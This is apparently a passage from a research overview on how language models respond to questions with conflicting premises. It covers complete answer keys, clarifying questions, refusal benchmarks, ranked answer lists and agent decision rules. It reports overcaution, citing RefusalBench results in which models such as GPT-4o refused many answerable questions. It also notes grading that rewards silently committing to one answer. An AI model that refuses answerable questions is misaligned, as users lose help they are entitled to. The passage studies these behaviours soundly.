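A separate test set should also come from a different source. One language model wrote all of FlowEdit's problems, so those for training and validation may share patterns that a trained model can exploit. Saparina and Lapata's models did much worse on a new dataset with real databases. Their fine-tuned model found every valid answer for 58.8% of ambiguous requests in its original dataset and 9.1% in the new one, while their model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.1% to 49.1%. Like the fine-tuned model, FlowEdit learns by imitating examples, and Tang and colleagues don't report a test on problems from another source.

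### How to build a complete answer key

A more reliable test would start from formal conditions instead of a planned number of answers. A solver can list every maximal consistent subset with MARCO, the search algorithm described earlier. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) proves that the list is complete when the algorithm stops. MARCO records the subsets it has ruled out as a logical formula, and it stops when no subset satisfies the formula, because none is left to check. The solver would then compute the answer for each maximal subset and confirm that it is unique. This would have exposed the third case in the warehouse problem before anyone wrote the key.

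Finding only the largest consistent subset, as *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) aims to do for claims in ordinary language, can miss valid answers. Suppose four notes say that a shop is open, that it is closed, that the clerk is in whenever it is open, and that the clerk is out. The largest consistent subset drops only the note that the shop is open. A test based on that subset would miss two smaller maximal consistent subsets, one in which the shop is open and the clerk is in, and another in which the shop is open and the clerk is out.

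The grading rule must also require the full set of valid answers. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes reasoning problems for which a program lists all the solutions, but a model gets full credit for any one of them, which would reward silently committing to one answer.

After the solver produces the key, people would need to check that the written question includes every condition and no others. They should also state any assumption the key depends on, such as that the backpack has only one price. The test should include a sound version of each question with a conflict, for example with one price tag and one discount, to measure surplus answers. Some questions should also have figures that only appear to conflict, like the running totals in the marble problem.

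*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) shows how to find out why an answer is missing. Hou and Tang gave models logic puzzles with two to six known solutions and no conflicts. When the models could give any solution, they usually gave the same one. On the six-solution puzzles, the most frequent solution made up 58% to 72% of their valid responses, compared with an expected 26% from random choice. Hou and Tang then added clues that left only one solution. On the main set of puzzles, the models found that solution in 95% to 100% of attempts on average, even when they had rarely given it before.

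A similar check would work for conflicting premises. If a model leaves $45.76 out of its list for the backpack question, the tester can tell it that the $50 tag and the 30% discount are correct and ask again. A correct answer would show that the model can do the calculation but didn't list that branch, while a wrong one would suggest a calculation error, which may be the more common failure in FlowEdit's 4B model.

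Hou and Tang also fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting responses for their main tests. A test of FlowEdit could do the same by choosing the checkpoint and penalty weight on validation problems, then running the test set once. It should score both the hypotheses and the answers, and report coverage and validity separately.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, the test should compare FlowEdit with the same model fine-tuned on the same examples without the penalty. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the test would need about 1,000 questions per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.34 from 0.40. Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce that number. The test also needs enough questions for each number of valid answers, particularly four, for which the current results are least reliable.

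## When should a model choose, ask, stop or list the alternatives?

The right response depends on how many conflicts the question contains, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the user can resolve the conflicts. Listing the alternatives suits questions with one or two conflicts, and asking the user suits those with many. Choosing one answer is reasonable when a mistake would not be serious and the reply states the assumption. Stopping makes most sense when any answer could do harm. No user study seems to have compared listing with asking, so this advice rests partly on a calculation and partly on separate tests of each response.

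### Choosing the better-supported source

When sources disagree about a fact, a model has reason to choose one answer, because there is usually a true one. Someone who asks where Richard Nixon died wants to know the city, not which cities the sources mention. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the true answer when a text disagrees with a knowledge graph, a database of short facts such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". They put plausible errors into one of the two sources and warned the models that the evidence might conflict.

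The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right answer to questions that either source could answer alone. In the "list first" columns, the model listed every candidate answer with an explanation and then chose among them.

| Model | Sources agree | Graph wrong | Graph wrong, list first | Text wrong | Text wrong, list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 43.1% | 46.6% | 41.9% |
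| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 13.3% | 52.4% | 21.6% |

The score of GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, fell from 87.3% to 32.1% when the graph was wrong and to 51.9% when the text was wrong. Models that answered directly tended to follow the graph. Step-by-step reasoning often moved them towards the text, and they cited its "detailed context" as the reason, although neither brevity nor detail makes a source reliable. Listing the candidates first helped when the graph was wrong and hurt when the text was wrong, so it seems to have changed which source the models favored more than it improved their judgment.

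Choosing was hard in this test because the models had little to go on except their own knowledge. A newer date or an official author would give a model a better reason to prefer one source. The scoring also penalizes caution. In a version of the Nixon question where the text was wrong, GPT-4o first answered with both New York City and Los Angeles, which doesn't count as an exact match. When it reasoned step by step, it chose Los Angeles, which is wrong. Giving both cities and naming the source of each would have been more useful than choosing Los Angeles.

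### Asking the user

Asking is best when the answer depends on something only the user knows. For example, if a user wants a packing list of 60 items for a camping trip but sets a word limit too low to fit them, the model can't tell which matters more to the user.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Yan, Li and colleagues gave six models about 650 pictures, each with an instruction that had a hidden flaw. In one example, a web page's title gives a lipstick's brand as MAC, but the page's specification table lists a different one. Other instructions referred to a missing object, could apply to several objects, or were impossible to carry out.

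| Model | No mention of questions | Allowed to ask | Required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 58.2% | 96.3% |

When o3 could choose whether to ask, it asked in only 14% of cases, although nearly all its questions were relevant. Requiring a question therefore made the model use an ability it otherwise rarely used. But the columns aren't directly comparable, because a direct answer had to deal with the flaw correctly, while a question only had to be relevant to it. Nobody answered the questions, so the last column doesn't show how many tasks the models would have completed. Every instruction was flawed, so the test can't show how often the same rule would produce needless questions.

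*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models also rarely asked about ambiguous wording on their own, even though they could recognize ambiguity, and that Claude models asked most often.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions for a question to help: a direct answer would have been wrong, the model can't find the missing information itself, the user can provide it, and the model could then answer correctly. Sarah may not be able to provide it. She has heard both 20% and 30%, so asking her which discount is right would only send her back to the clerk. A list of four totals would at least show her how the clerk's answer would affect what she pays.

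Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the decision as a comparison of expected values. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want and weigh them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if

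expected value after the answer − cost of asking and answering > expected value of acting now

In a simulated kitchen, an assistant had to cook while respecting preferences it didn't know, such as one for non-dairy milk. With a few examples in the prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

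When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction can provide the same information as the answer to a question. This supports giving a best guess and stating the assumption behind it. If the assumption isn't stated, the user may not realize there is anything to correct. However, the users in these tests were language models, and the requests were ambiguous or incomplete rather than contradictory.

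An assistant's questions can also make real users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation. Some recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one week.

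| Result | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged when the error was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. The questions raised acceptance of good and bad recommendations by similar amounts, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. If the same happens with conflicting premises, someone who has just answered a question about a discount may be less likely to notice that the assistant then applied it wrongly. The study compared asking questions with answering directly, so it doesn't show whether listing the alternatives would help people notice more errors.

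### Stopping and explaining the fault

A contradiction can mean that something went wrong before the question reached the model. If a gauge reading contradicts the physics of a beam, an engineer may need to inspect the gauge before using any calculated value. Stopping is also safer when a program will read only the final number and ignore any warning. Refusal benchmarks and Soohak favor stopping.

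RefusalBench tests whether models refuse only when they can't answer reliably. Muhamed and colleagues started with questions that the leading models could answer and used language models to alter each question or its documents in one of 176 ways. The tested model was supposed to answer despite minor changes, but if a change made a reliable answer impossible, it had to refuse and choose the code for the correct reason.

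Claude Sonnet 4 did best on questions with a single document, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, it did so in only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%. These results cover six kinds of flaw, including contradictions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A model can refuse often and still be poor at judging which questions to refuse. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that missed fewer flaws tended to refuse more answerable questions. Extra reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's refusals by less than one percentage point.

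Even a justified refusal doesn't have to end the reply. After explaining the fault, the model can usually give the answer under each hypothesis.

### Listing every valid answer

Tang and colleagues argue that research on rejecting faulty questions, or asking users to repair them, overlooks that conflicting problems are typically "multiply solvable". Listing the alternatives is especially helpful when the user can't reply quickly or doesn't yet know which condition is wrong. It also keeps the model from making a decision that belongs to the user.

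Listing the alternatives is difficult in practice because the list has to be right, and even the best model in FlowEdit got it exactly right less than half the time. An incomplete list could mislead someone who assumes the true answer is on it.

A list can also make a weak source seem as reliable as a strong one. Suppose Sarah read "20% off" on an official sign, while a stranger in the queue told her 30%. Both figures lead to consistent hypotheses, so both belong in the valid answer set. If the reply lists both without comment, Sarah might think they are equally likely.

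A model can meet this objection by ranking the list. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the 20% discount is right and, independently, an 80% chance that the $50 tag is right.

| Price and discount | Total | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| $50 and 20% | $51.16 | 72% |
| $40 and 20% | $42.52 | 18% |
| $50 and 30% | $45.76 | 8% |
| $40 and 30% | $38.20 | 2% |

The ranking keeps every valid total but puts the best-supported one first. A reader who stops at the right case would read 1.4 rows on average, compared with 2.5 if the order were random. The ranking depends on estimates of how likely each case is, and these can be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues' results show that models can favor a source for poor reasons, and a model's stated confidence can be badly calibrated. When there is no sound basis for a percentage, the reply can still give the reason for its order, such as "the 20% figure comes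 from the shop's sign".

### What each response costs

A simple model shows how the best response changes with the number of conflicts. Suppose a question has n independent two-way conflicts, and it takes 10 seconds to read a branch and 20 seconds to answer a question. The user knows which side of each conflict is right once the reply points it out. Without that help, the model's preferred side is right 90% of the time. If a wrong guess costs L seconds, the average costs are:

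list = 10 × 2ⁿ

ask = 20n + 10

guess = 10 + (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × L

The last two include 10 seconds to read the final answer. The table gives all the costs in seconds.

| Conflicts | List every branch | Ask about each conflict | Guess, if a mistake costs 1 minute | Guess, if a mistake costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 21 | 124 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 26 | 173 |
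| 10 | 10,240 | 210 | 49 | 401 |

When a mistake wastes a lot of time, listing the alternatives takes the least time overall for one or two conflicts, and asking questions takes the least for three or more. With ten conflicts, reading the full list would take nearly three hours. When a mistake wastes only a minute, guessing takes the least time regardless of the number of conflicts, even though the guess would be wrong about 65% of the time with ten.

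The likelihood of each side of a conflict matters as much as the time lost to a mistake. With one conflict and a guess that is right 90% of the time, guessing is better than asking if a mistake loses less than 200 seconds. If both sides are equally likely, the limit falls to 40 seconds.

These figures are only illustrative, and there are ways to make a long list cheaper. With ten conflicts, the 11 most likely of the 1,024 branches have a combined probability of 74%, so a ranked list could show those and say that it is incomplete. A formula can sometimes replace the list altogether. Every total in the backpack question equals

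1.08 × (price × (1 − discount) + 12) − 5

Sarah could use this no matter how many prices and discounts she had heard. The model can also shorten its questions by leaving out conflicts that don't affect the answer, such as the one over the customer's city in the bank example.

### Agents that have to act

An agent can list several plans, but it often can't carry them all out, so it needs a rule for when to act. It could write two drafts of an email, but sending both would confuse the recipient. It also can't delete a file under one hypothesis and keep it under another.

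Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose one based on whether the uncertainty changes the action:

| Situation | Next step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One action is acceptable in every possible case | Act | Bring $52 in cash, which covers all four totals |
| Every case has an acceptable action, but no action suits them all | Ask the question that decides between them | Enter the exact price of Sarah's purchase in an expense report |
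| No action meets all the requirements | Propose the cheapest permitted change | Raise the word limit for the camping checklist |

They tested this rule on 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. A program determined the correct next step for each task. Half the tasks called for action and half for a question or a change to the requirements. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of the tasks. It chose wrongly in about 14% of the tasks where it should have acted, but in less than 1% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 5, these error rates were about 22% and 4%.

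o3 did the opposite when it was free to ask, perhaps partly because these prompts offered asking as one of several set options. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In a separate test with pairs of similar tasks, only one of which called for action, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs. When Li, Lin and colleagues specified what each kind of response had to contain, the share rose to 98.3%. The tasks involved unknown preferences, unclear goals or impossible requirements, one at a time, so the results don't show how well the rule works when factual sources conflict.

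### What developers tell their models

OpenAI (2025) took a similar approach in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It told assistants to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists another guideline, from an earlier version, which told assistants to state their assumptions and to ask questions when appropriate. Neither guideline specifies how many alternatives a reply should give.

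OpenAI has since revised these rules. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice of another revision on October 29, which reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and removed most of its detailed guidance on style.

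In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules and fixed procedures, and tries to explain the rules it does set. The document also covers how Claude should balance the interests of Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them, whose instructions may conflict.
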